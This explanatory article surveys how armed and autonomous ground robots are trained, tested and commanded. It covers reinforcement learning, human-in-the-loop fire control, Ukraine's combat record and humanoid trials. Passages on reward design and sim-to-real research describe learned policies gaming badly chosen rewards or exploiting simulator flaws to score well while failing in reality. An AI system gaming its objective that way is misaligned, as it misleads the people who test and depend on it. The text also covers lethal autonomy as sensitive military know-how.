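# Training soldier robots: how autonomous ground combat systems learn, are tested and are commanded

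## What a soldier robot is and what training one means

A soldier robot is a ground machine, on wheels, tracks or legs, that does a combat job a soldier would otherwise do. The usual form today is the uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), which is driven remotely or by its own software. Shephard Media's *Armed UGVs become a mature reality as battlefield roles expand* notes that armies have adopted armed UGVs more slowly than armed drones. Ukrainian engineers have driven much of the recent development.

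Engineers increasingly build the software of such machines by machine learning. The program develops its own detailed rules from examples or from trial and error, so engineers do not write down what the vehicle should do at each rock or ditch. An army that wants to use the product has to ask what it would ask about any weapon, along with some of what it would ask about a recruit, such as what training it needs and who gives it orders. *How to Train Your AI Soldier Robots* (2020), by Thomas Hamilton, a physicist at the US research institute RAND, discusses several of these questions. Hamilton wrote it before most of the relevant evidence existed.

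### Body, movement and fire

*U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2018 Congressional Research Service report, follows the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in defining a robot as a powered machine that acts under direct human control, computer control or both. It defines autonomy as the level of independence that humans grant a system to carry out a given task. Autonomy comes in degrees and can differ between tasks, so one vehicle can have a great deal of autonomy in driving and none in shooting.

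Autonomy also differs from automation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a welding robot, which works reliably because engineers have arranged the factory around it. An autonomous robot has to perceive surroundings that haven't been arranged for it and choose its actions to suit them. A battlefield is an extreme case because an opponent is altering the surroundings to make the robot fail.

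A robot's body limits what any software can make it do. In autumn 2026 the US Army announced the winners of a competition for humanoid (roughly person-shaped) robots. Robert Griffin, whose team at IHMC Robotics was one of the five winners, told Military Times that no existing robot can run at 28 miles an hour with a 50-pound load and keep working for 24 hours (*US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, 2026). His team's robot walked through a field on voice commands but failed to tip soil into a bucket, and it later collapsed and was taken away on a gurney.

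Wheeled vehicles are much further along, and the same driving software can now work on different vehicles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called RACER in 2021 to produce a package of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle off road. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), the package works without satellite positioning or a prepared map, and the agency has run it on a light buggy and a heavy tracked chassis.

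RACER also provides an example of a machine that drives itself but fires only when a human orders it to. On 15 October 2026 four RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemies at Fort Knox in Kentucky. An operator received a tip from satellite imagery and assigned the area, and the vehicles found their own way there. The lead vehicle detected a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped to wait for orders. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on the Army's own article, reports that the operator received a cropped picture of each detection and that a simulated rocket then struck a target about 275 metres away. Jason Gregory, a DARPA adviser, said in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* that the vehicles move and detect targets autonomously but "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull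 the trigger". The organisers published no figures for hits, misses or response times, so the exercise does not show how well this division of labour works.

Engineers and lawyers call this arrangement, in which a person must approve each attack, a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Congressional Research Service reproduces 2017 Pentagon wording, since replaced, that counts "on the loop" weapons as autonomous because an attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it.

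Operator approval can still be a weak safeguard. The Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount that the US Marine Corps has chosen for air defence, detects, identifies and tracks targets, then prompts an operator for permission to fire. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* points out that this reduces human oversight to one decision, perhaps a hurried one, based largely on what the software reports. The maker replied that "robust software protections" prevent fully autonomous attacks. If so, the difference between a supervised gun and an autonomous one is in the software, and inspecting the hardware would not reveal it.

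At least one company, the start-up Scout AI, has tested a system that can carry out an attack without human intervention once it receives a command. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes the trial, which took place in California. A person typed in a command, a large AI model planned the mission, and smaller models aboard a ground vehicle and its drones carried it out. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck. The company expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready for use.

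### How the machine learns

Training produces a policy, which in machine learning means the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Researchers write it as $\pi(u \mid x)$, the probability that the robot takes action $u$ when it is in state $x$. For a vehicle, the state might include its speed, its tilt and the shape of the ground ahead, and the action might be a steering angle and a throttle setting.

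In reinforcement learning the policy improves by trial and error. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and training adjusts the policy to earn more of it. The quantity to maximise, as Gammelli and colleagues define it, looks like this when written out term by term:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\,\big]$$

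Here $J(\pi)$ is the score of the policy $\pi$, $T$ is the number of time steps in an attempt, and $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt. Chance affects each attempt, so the same policy can produce many trajectories, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ denotes their average, weighted by the probability $p_{\pi}(\tau)$ of each. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value when $\gamma = 0.99$ but almost none when $\gamma = 0.9$, so training with the lower value will produce a policy that favours near-term rewards.

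The probability of a trajectory has a structure of its own:

$$p_{\pi}(\tau) = p_0(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(u_t \mid x_t)\,p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,u_t)$$

The first factor is the chance of starting in state $x_0$. Inside the product, $\pi$ describes the robot's choice of action $u_t$ at each step, and $p$ is the chance that this action in state $x_t$ leads to state $x_{t+1}$. Training can change only $\pi$. If $p$ on the battlefield differs from $p$ in training, the policy has been trained to maximise an average that doesn't match battlefield conditions.

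A small exercise from the same textbook illustrates the method. A program moves around a grid of squares and scores −1 in every square except certain final ones, where it scores 0. At first it wanders. Training repeatedly estimates how much reward typically follows from each square and shifts the policy towards moves that lead to better squares, until the program takes the shortest route to a final square without anyone having described that route to it.

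People still have to choose the reward, and it is easy to choose badly. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that arbitrary choices of observations, actions and rewards do not generally produce a useful policy. If a designer rewards a scout vehicle only for reaching a hilltop quickly, staying out of sight adds nothing to the sum above unless it saves time. The trained vehicle will then drive along the skyline if that is faster.

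Imitation learning does not need a reward. People record themselves driving the robot or a simulated copy of it, and training adjusts the policy until it gives a high probability to the action the person took in each recorded state. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, is known to recover poorly from mistakes, because good drivers rarely get into trouble and their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. A small error can carry the robot into a state that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a bigger one.

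Behaviour cloning is a special case of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Supervised learning also produces recognisers, the programs that find targets in camera images. People label a large set of images ("truck", "tank", "person"), and training adjusts the program's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The trained recogniser gives each object a label and a score, and somebody has to decide the minimum score for reporting a target. Lowering this threshold reduces missed targets but increases false alarms. The program can report only the labels it has learned, so one trained on "person" and "vehicle" cannot report "person trying to surrender".

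A soldier robot may contain several learned parts, and good results for one don't show that another works. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, treats recognising an object, choosing a feasible action and learning from the outcome as distinct requirements. It also separates execution from training. A robot at work continually responds to new observations, but its parameters need not change as it does so. Training can happen later, using recorded experience, and the new version needs validation before release. Stuart Young, DARPA's manager for RACER, says in *RACER's finish line* that retraining for unfamiliar terrain used to take weeks and now takes a day.

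Most reinforcement learning for robots begins in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body, its sensors and the ground would behave. The main reason, according to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), is that learning from scratch on real hardware is likely to be very unsafe and very slow, because the robot has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. A simulated vehicle can roll over ten thousand times without damaging any hardware. Engineers can also simulate high-speed collisions and broken parts, which are hard to stage in reality. Simulators can also speed up training. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a widely available simulator that runs thousands of copies of a training scene in parallel on graphics chips. An earlier version had already cut training times for complex tasks from days to hours.

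A policy trained in simulation can perform worse on a physical machine, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), researchers trained controllers for a skid-steer loader, a small construction vehicle, to perform manoeuvres such as balancing. Controllers trained with perfect simulated sensors were unreliable on the real loader, so the team added random noise to the simulated measurements. It also varied the simulated machine's physical properties from one training run to the next.

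### Hamilton's conjecture

Hamilton wrote the essay in response to a call for ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the US government. Hamilton starts by observing that machine learning can produce behaviour that no designer intended and no human or animal has shown before. Armies developed ranks and doctrine, the official principles by which forces organise and fight, to manage human behaviour. Hamilton expects armies to still need both for robots, but expects that the two will not be enough.

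In Hamilton's scheme, training comes first. The software learns from its mistakes in virtual testbeds and, where feasible, in realistic field exercises, and it keeps learning as missions and threats change. Hamilton argues for realism by analogy with people, who learn best from realistic training, and sees no reason why machines should differ. The loader supports this in one respect, since leaving out sensor noise did harm. But its engineers also deliberately varied the simulated machine, which suggests that varied experience matters as well as realism.

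Hamilton stresses that an army must train every soldier separately but can copy what one experienced robot has learned into any number of others. The drawback is that identical robots will respond identically to the same event, so an enemy who discovers how to fool one can fool them all. Hamilton therefore proposes a library of different "personalities", meaning complex patterns of behaviour rather than human qualities. Developers would create them by training software for the same mission on somewhat different testbeds. Hamilton again argues by analogy, this time with human teams and the dangers of groupthink, but does not account for the extra testing that each added personality would require.

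Hamilton thinks it unlikely that anyone will fully understand such a personality or predict everything it does. Traits that served well in one set of situations may be dangerous in another. Engineers would call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Commanders would have to learn from experience what their machines can do, as generals have always done with troops, and in that sense it is "the AI troops that will have to train their commanders". This is hard to reconcile with the call for continuous retraining, because a commander who has spent months learning a robot's habits knows less about it after an update.

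The last part of the argument concerns authority. Hamilton imagines several hundred underwater robots swimming up a river on a mission. An enemy spots and attacks them, communications are poor, and someone must decide whether to retreat. That decision will probably fall to a mid-level commander that is one of the robots and has only partial information. The others must be able to identify whose orders are legitimate, so the group needs a hierarchy and cannot rely on the simple local rules of a swarm. The example concerns only movement. Hamilton does not discuss the law of war or whether the robot in command could also order the others to fire.

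All of this is conjecture. Hamilton calls it speculation, describes the new forms of organisation as impossible to predict, and reports no experiment. Much of it can be tested, though. Trials on physical machines can show how much of the skill learned in a virtual testbed carries over to mud and rubble, and experiments with teams of learning agents can show whether varied partners do better than copies of the best one. Exercises and laboratory studies can measure whether people who work with a robot learn to judge it correctly or merely come to trust it. It is less clear that any amount of testing could show a robot to be reliable when, by Hamilton's own account, nobody fully predicts its behaviour. A hierarchy can also determine which machine gives the order to retreat, but not whether a machine may lawfully give the order to kill, or who is responsible when the order is wrong.

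## Combat records: what armed ground robots have done

Armies have been trying to field armed ground robots for more than twenty years. When these robots have fought, a remote operator has almost always driven them, aimed their weapons and fired.

The MULE, an early American attempt at an armed ground robot, never reached combat. It was a six-wheeled, 2.5-ton vehicle meant to support infantry on foot, part of a US Army programme called Future Combat Systems. In 2002, engineers working on a forerunner expected an armed vehicle by 2008. The MULE was meant to find its own way over rough ground, but soldiers on the network would have operated its weapons remotely. The Army cancelled the transport and mine-clearing versions in December 2009 and the armed one in July 2011.

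Russia sent the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, to the war in Syria. One person controls it by radio, in principle from at least three kilometres away. A research institute of the Russian defence ministry found that it worked poorly in Syria and could not carry out many of the missions it was given. An industry source claimed "high performance" for the same deployment but added that engineers were improving the vehicle's range, response time and data bandwidth, which suggests trouble with the control link. Russia took the Uran-9 into service anyway in January 2019.

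### Ukraine's mission count

Nearly all the other evidence comes from Ukraine's war with Russia. Ukrainian units completed 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026, and the number rose every month to reach 31,398 in October, according to the Ministry of Defence figures in 24 Kanal's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026). The ten months add up to about 171,000 missions. The ministry takes its figures from Delta, the army's battlefield-management software. Units log each successful mission there and earn "e-points", which they can exchange for equipment on an official online marketplace, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

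The points give units a reason to report their missions, so the count is probably more complete than most wartime statistics. But it includes only successful missions, and some of the growth may come from units that have only recently started logging them. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that the number of units using ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Dividing the ministry's totals by those numbers gives about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the increase came from additional units.

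Ukraine's ground robots are used mostly for transport. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that logistics made up the vast majority of January's missions (Hubina 2026, *Ukrainian ground robots carry out over 7,000 missions per month*). In the 3rd Assault Brigade, a heavy user, about 95 per cent of ground-robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat, according to Bidochko. The manufacturer Tencore has delivered more than 4,000 vehicles to the army and says that only "a very small number" of them fight (Rozouvan 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*).

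The national total may not include attacks, because Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Robots at work* (2026), describes the same monthly series as "logistics and evacuation missions". Applying the brigade's 2 per cent to that total, which would give some 600 attacks in October, is therefore unreliable. Engineering jobs have no published total either, although RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) lists minelaying and mine clearing among the tasks for which Ukraine has used robots extensively.

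Robots do all this hauling because of small attack drones. Pilots on both sides steer first-person-view (FPV) drones through an onboard camera and can hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. Trucks cannot cross that strip, and soldiers on foot cross it at great risk. A ground robot carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), and nobody dies if it is hit. The 3rd Assault Brigade's monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later.

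### Losses and their causes

Tencore's chief executive said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. Ukraine has mostly accepted frequent losses, Bidochko writes, because armour adds weight and heat and makes each vehicle more expensive to replace. The ministry contracted for more than 22,000 ground vehicles in roughly the first half of 2026.

Whether a mission justifies losing a robot depends on its purpose. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukrainian forces lost six robots trying to rescue him before a seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to collect a casualty from about 12 kilometres away. An FPV drone hit the robot and its operators briefly lost contact with it, but the wounded man survived.

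The failure rate of such missions is much less certain. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. AI Directory attributes what appears to be the same figure to a marine officer who was talking only about evacuations. Because this is one man's estimate for one of the hardest jobs, it can't be taken as the failure rate of the whole fleet. It is still worth considering because the official series leaves failures out.

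People who work with the machines blame failures mainly on drones, terrain and lost communications. The terrain problem comes partly from testing. Nazar, who commands a ground-robot unit in the 108th Separate Assault Battalion, says in Euromaidan Press' *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil* that many platforms do well in controlled trials and then fail on their first use in combat. Bidochko says vehicles that perform well on test ranges often meet their hardest ground for the first time at the front, and that one suited to a town may get stuck in dense woodland. Units end up modifying vehicles themselves.

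Communications may be the harder problem. Designers built many early robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the danger zone. The robots travel at 15 kilometres an hour or less and make detours, so an operator may need hours of unbroken contact. In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*, a communications specialist known as Flash says that a robot that loses its only control channel either stops or goes out of control, and is an easy target in both cases.

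Crews switch between several kinds of link, each with a weakness. Jamming, bad weather or a hill can break a radio link. Nobody can jam a fibre-optic cable, but it limits how far the robot can go, and a blast can cut it. The satellite service Starlink reaches further and is harder to jam than ordinary radio, though Russia has fielded systems since mid-2026 that flood its frequencies. Even without interference, Starlink often cannot carry the continuous video that a fighting robot has to send back. A supply robot that loses its picture for ten seconds may end up in a ditch, but the loss matters more on an armed vehicle because the gunner cannot see who is in front of the gun.

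### Robots in attack and defence

The combat missions are few, but some are well described. An early one took place north of Kharkiv in December 2024, when Khartiia, a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, attacked a Russian position with aerial and ground drones and no infantry. One ground vehicle carried a machine-gun turret and another blew itself up at the target. The brigade's operators told UNITED24 Media, a state-run outlet, that they used several dozen machines and that all the operators stayed in constant contact. The assault required a good-sized team of people, although none of them entered the trench.

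Ukrainian forces have concluded that the gun used to pin down defenders is best mounted on an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), according to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, writing in Defense One (2025). Pinning down defenders requires sustained fire from outside a prepared position, and drones soon find soldiers who attempt it.

In 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps used one tracked robot, a Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, to defend a contested intersection for 45 days. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), drones overhead watched for Russian movement and passed targets to a remote operator. An officer of the corps said that only the robot was present at the position. This spared soldiers from living at the intersection, but they still had to maintain and reload the robot. The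 Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that it needed this every 48 hours, which comes to about 22 services over the 45 days.

In July 2026, Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment sent two ground vehicles with heavy machine guns and three aerial drones, without infantry, to attack five Russian soldiers near Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. The soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and were hiding in two houses. The regiment said all five died, in a statement and video reported by Gwara Media (2026). Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, reports that human operators controlled all five machines. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at RUSI, told Noone that Starlink had made the operation possible.

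This is good evidence that operators can clear a building with remote-controlled guns. But the target was a small party on ground that Ukraine otherwise held, so the attack doesn't show that they could take a fortified line. Noone also writes that the Russians never heard the robots and were confident that nobody knew they were there, but this can only be a guess because all five Russians died.

In a raid the same month, an uncrewed boat carried a robot with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit and put it ashore, where it engaged targets. Bidochko describes the weapon as a remotely operated module with AI-assisted targeting. According to Noone, the outcome is unclear.

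Russian soldiers have also surrendered to robots. In the summer of 2025, remotely controlled wagons, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, approached a Russian position in eastern Ukraine. One blew up and the others waited. A cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" then appeared above the trench, and two soldiers walked over to the Ukrainian lines, according to the Deccan Herald's account of the video. Infantry still had to go in and secure the ground, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report*. In January 2026, three Russians surrendered to an armed UGV near Lyman. The Lowy Institute calls this probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, although the 2025 surrender may count as an earlier one.

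Fedorov said more than 100 people surrendered "thanks to" unmanned systems that winter. The figure includes surrenders to flying drones as well as ground robots, so it can't be used to count surrenders to UGVs. In the cases described in detail, humans were watching through the cameras and could read the sign and hold their fire. That is much easier than having a program recognise surrender.

### How much the machines do by themselves

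Ground robots at the front have little autonomy. RAND assesses that they are mostly still remotely operated and that any autonomy they have is for specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator. They do not generally drive themselves. Bidochko, a policy fellow at the European Policy Institute in Kyiv, similarly says that most systems sold as autonomous follow a preset route or steer around simple obstacles, while the operator makes the important decisions.

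*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Ukrainian companies building small plug-in modules that recognise targets or navigate. Each module is a chip with software and sometimes a camera, and it can be fitted to an attack drone or to a gun turret on a ground vehicle. DevDroid has added such a system to its armed robots to help operators spot people at longer range, though the operator still fires. As with the American gun mount described earlier, replacing the operator would mostly require a change of software.

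For now, officials say they don't want to let ground robots decide to kill. One told Small Wars Journal that Ukrainian forces are fighting in places where children and elderly people still live, and that giving ground robots this power would be "a very dangerous development". Ground robots can't yet fight reliably on their own, so the policy has not been tested. In the air, some Ukrainian drones can already finish an attack without a human in the loop when jamming cuts the link.

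Manufacturers' statements vary with what they sell. The head of Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots, estimates that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. This is a guess, but the company gains little from it. Mike LeBlanc, a co-founder of the American humanoid maker Foundation, returned from Ukraine describing "a complete robot war", with robots as the main fighters and humans in support. That is arguable if he meant the air war, but it is hard to reconcile with the record of a brigade whose ground robots fight in only 2 per cent of their missions.

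None of the ground operations described above shows a robot choosing a person and attacking without an operator. The robots come closest to acting independently when they drive. 24 Kanal's *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* describes a tactic in which large drones set ground robots down more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and the robots then make their own way to assigned targets. It is unclear how much of that journey happens without a person. Even machines with the latest computer vision struggle on the churned-up ground between the armies, according to Noone, which is one reason researchers are so interested in teaching robots to drive and walk by reinforcement learning.

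### Humanoids

In February 2026 Foundation sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine. Nobody claims that they fought, but accounts of their job differ. The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a reprint of a TIME article, describes it as initially reconnaissance support. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, later told CNBC that the main task had been to deliver ammunition to forward positions, according to Alo's *Terminator u Ukrajini*. Industriemagazin's *Humanoide Roboter an der Front* (2026) also describes a supply run, again based on the company's account.

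The MK-1 is about as tall as a man and weighs around 80 kilograms. By Alo's account, it carries up to 20 kilograms, is not waterproof and has too little battery life for wide use, though the article doesn't say how many hours it runs. For a rough sense of the usual scale, the developers of Alex, the humanoid that collapsed at the US Army's competition, claim that it runs for more than two hours on a battery and carries over 15 kilograms, according to 24 Kanal's *Військові гуманоїди виходять із лабораторій*. A Ukrainian supply robot carries at least ten times as much. Military Times reported that Alex also needed a person with a remote control to get through woods and over gravel.

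Foundation has promised a stronger successor to the MK-1, but sources disagree on how much it will carry. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* gives it twice the MK-1's payload, which would be about 40 kilograms. The TIME article gives 175 pounds, or nearly 80 kilograms. Reports also differ on how the trials went. Militarnyi's headline describes limited suitability, but RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026), which cites Militarnyi, refers to successful tests in a photo caption. Neither article gives the number of trips attempted and completed.

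In July 2026 Brave1, Ukraine's state defence-technology cluster, nevertheless announced a grant competition for two-legged robots that would begin with simple jobs and add harder ones later. Noone reports that the army considered current humanoids heavy, expensive and prone to falling over. None of the 67 new ground robots that the defence ministry approved for use in the first half of 2026 walked on two legs, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* (2026).

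Fedorov, by then out of office, set a more aggressive timetable at a technology conference in Lviv in late September. His privately run "Army of Robots" project aims for a first confirmed battlefield result with a humanoid within six months. The twelve-month goal is an assault in which a robot does the most dangerous part without infantry, as 24 Kanal's *Армия роботов* reports. Mediafax's *Ucraina anunță un nou proiect militar* (2026) describes the first goal as a humanoid killing a Russian soldier. "Battlefield result" could be a lower bar, because Fedorov also talked about humanoids reloading a machine gun, changing a battery or installing a sensor, and any of these might count as one. The six months run until late March 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no report that anyone had met the goal under either reading.

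China's military is also working towards humanoid robots for combat, according to a Reuters report cited in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* (Parakilas, 2026). Parakilas thinks that wheeled and tracked robots will keep their lead for some time because they are simpler and cheaper, sit lower to the ground and may survive longer. Humanoids also do nothing to solve the power and jamming problems that ground robots already have.

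Foundation's founders have two replies. Pathak has argued that legs are now "easier than wheels" because reinforcement learning has made walking software much simpler. That may be true, but Parakilas's objection is mostly about hardware. A humanoid has around 20 motors, and a small fault in one can disable the whole robot. During TIME's visit to the company, Phantoms fell more than once. LeBlanc argues that a machine with hands could use all the weapons and vehicles the US military already owns. Hands add little for heavy weapons, since Ukrainians already bolt ordinary machine guns and grenade launchers to tracked vehicles. They would help more with the fiddly work on Fedorov's list. Somebody has to reload the robot at the intersection every two days, for example, because a turret can't reload itself.

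Legged robots may also be useful without being humanoid. RAND concedes that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop today's robots. Tollast expects four-legged robots to reach the front well before two-legged ones.

### Who keeps the record

Almost everything known about these operations comes from someone with a stake in them. The 33rd Regiment released the Dobropillya video, and Khartiia's own operators described its assault. Units have little reason to publish footage of their robots failing, so reports of failures tend to come from the enemy.

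In early November 2026, Russian channels circulated footage of what they said was an assault near Lyman by 28 Ukrainian ground robots, 18 with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight packed with explosives. They claimed that Russian drones had stopped the attack and destroyed all the robots. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) found no Ukrainian confirmation of the action by 6 November and could not establish the number of vehicles or the result. If the Russian claim is true, this was among the largest robot attacks yet and a complete failure. 24 Kanal accepted the figure of 28 and acknowledged the Russian claim to have stopped the robots, but presented the operation as a victory because no Ukrainian infantryman had taken part.

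Claims also change as news outlets repeat them. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that unmanned platforms had captured an enemy position by themselves for the first time in the war. 404 Media noted that he did not name the operation, and suggested that Khartiia's earlier assault fitted the description. Euromaidan Press later gave April 2026 as the date of the capture. Someone who read both accounts could easily count one event twice.

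The often-quoted 30 per cent cut in casualties is a projection rather than a measured result. It comes from a model that Ukraine's General Staff made in 2024, and it was an upper limit for units that used ground robots systematically. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has separately projected that units using robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer infantry by the end of 2026.

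Official statistics are also one-sided. Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces hit 4,073 Russian ground robots between 1 January and 23 November 2026, and that specialists checked a video of each strike, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). The monthly totals for Ukraine's own robots don't include losses or the number of missions attempted. October's 31,398 successes are therefore compatible with about 3,500 failures, if one mission in ten failed, or with another 31,398, if half did.

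The records show that a remotely operated machine gun on tracks can hold a crossroads or kill men in a house, but not how often such attempts succeed. They also show almost nothing about learned behaviour, since a human operator made the judgements in the well-described cases. The volunteer intelligence group InformNapalm, quoted in Focus's *Федоров представив "Армію роботів"* (2026), has proposed a more useful measure: how many hours of human presence in the danger zone the machines have replaced, and how many people in the rear it takes to keep them running. Ukraine's monthly totals include neither number.

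## Experiments in learning to move over rough ground

Engineers usually teach a robot to cross unmapped ground in a simulator. They generate patches of artificial terrain, have thousands of simulated robots learn to cross them by trial and error, and then load the resulting policy onto a physical machine. The policy needs no map because it responds to what the sensors detect a short distance ahead.

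### How a humanoid learned to hike

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) published enough of their settings in *SOLO* to show each step. Their humanoid, Omni, has a depth camera on its chest that measures the distance to each point in view. The policy sets new targets for 25 joints 50 times a second.

The team first trained a "teacher" policy that works only in the simulator, because it relies on the exact shape of the ground and the robot's exact speed, which a physical robot can only estimate. Roboticists call this privileged information. The teacher has to learn where to put the feet but not how to interpret camera images. The reward favoured keeping to a commanded speed and penalised sliding feet, stepping on edges and, most heavily, falling. The terrain got harder in stages, with steps rising from zero to 25 centimetres and gaps widening from 10 to 50 centimetres. The team ran 16,384 simulated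 robots at once for about 90 hours. At 50 decisions a second, that comes to roughly twelve years of walking.

Throughout training, the simulator kept changing the robot and the ground. The coefficient of sliding friction varied between 0.4 and 0.8, and the robot's waist could be up to 3 kilograms heavier or lighter than the real one. A random shove came every 10 to 15 seconds. Camera images arrived up to three frames late, with blur and missing pixels. This technique, domain randomisation, replaces the single score $J(\pi)$ of a policy with an average over many versions of the world:

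$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is one random draw of friction, mass, sensor noise and the other simulator settings, and $J_{\xi}(\pi)$ is the policy's score under those settings. A policy that works only when friction is exactly 0.6 will do badly on most draws. But the average covers only the ranges the engineers chose, so a good score doesn't show how the policy would perform outside them, such as on ice.

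A "student" policy then learned to do the teacher's job with the sensors that Omni really has. It received the last few depth images and joint readings, from which a separate network reconstructed the height of the ground in 5-centimetre squares. Ordinary copying compares the student's action with the teacher's at each moment and ignores where the student's action leads. Sun and colleagues therefore also changed the reward:

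$$r'_t = r_t - \beta\, d_{t+1}$$

The term $d_{t+1}$ is the squared difference between the two policies' actions one step later, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Because reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, the student learns to avoid actions that lead to places where it can no longer match the teacher. This addresses behaviour cloning's poor recovery from mistakes.

The researchers put the student on the physical robot without further training. Omni walked a continuous 1.5-kilometre outdoor route over stairs, slopes and grass without falling. In separate trials on seven kinds of obstacle, it succeeded 69 times out of 70, failing once, on stepping stones. Omni had not learned to navigate, and a person steered it by joystick throughout.

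### When the simulator flatters a policy

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that engineers often run together. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. The performance gap is what that difference costs a particular policy, which is the loss that most engineers mean by the sim-to-real gap:

$$G(\pi) = \big|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\big|$$

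Nobody can build a perfect simulator. Simulators usually treat materials as rigid and simplify friction and contact. They rarely model wear or the drop in a battery's voltage under load. A policy that tolerates these errors can still work well on a real robot, but a policy can also learn to exploit them, which makes its score in simulation misleadingly high.

*Hiking in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained with and without a penalty for stepping on edges, using a Unitree G1 humanoid. Policies rewarded for saving energy tend to take short steps and land on the nearest edge, which works in simulation but often makes a real robot slip. The policy trained without the penalty crossed gaps in 99.94 per cent of simulated attempts and three out of ten real ones. With the penalty, the success rate was 100 per cent in simulation and eight out of ten on the real robot.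 The simulated rates were almost identical, so the team could not have used them to predict which policy would fail more often on the real robot.

With only ten attempts, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The penalty still plausibly helped, because the measured fraction of the foot landing on solid ground near the gap was 0.21 without it and 0.84 with it. For some tasks the robot also needed specialised policies, and it had to stand still before switching between them, which would be a serious handicap under fire.

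### Driving a two-ton vehicle

Much of the research is on legged robots, but the machines at the front have wheels or tracks. Salvi and Krovi (2025), in *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation*, note that friction and tyre behaviour widen the gap between simulation and reality as vehicles get larger. Their test vehicle was a small robot that drove between cones at up to one metre a second.

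In *TADPO*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tried a much larger vehicle. With US Army funding, they wanted to train a policy that could drive between waypoints 80 metres apart and find its own way around ditches and obstacles. Plain reinforcement learning fails at this because a vehicle that acts at random almost never gets far enough to earn a useful reward.

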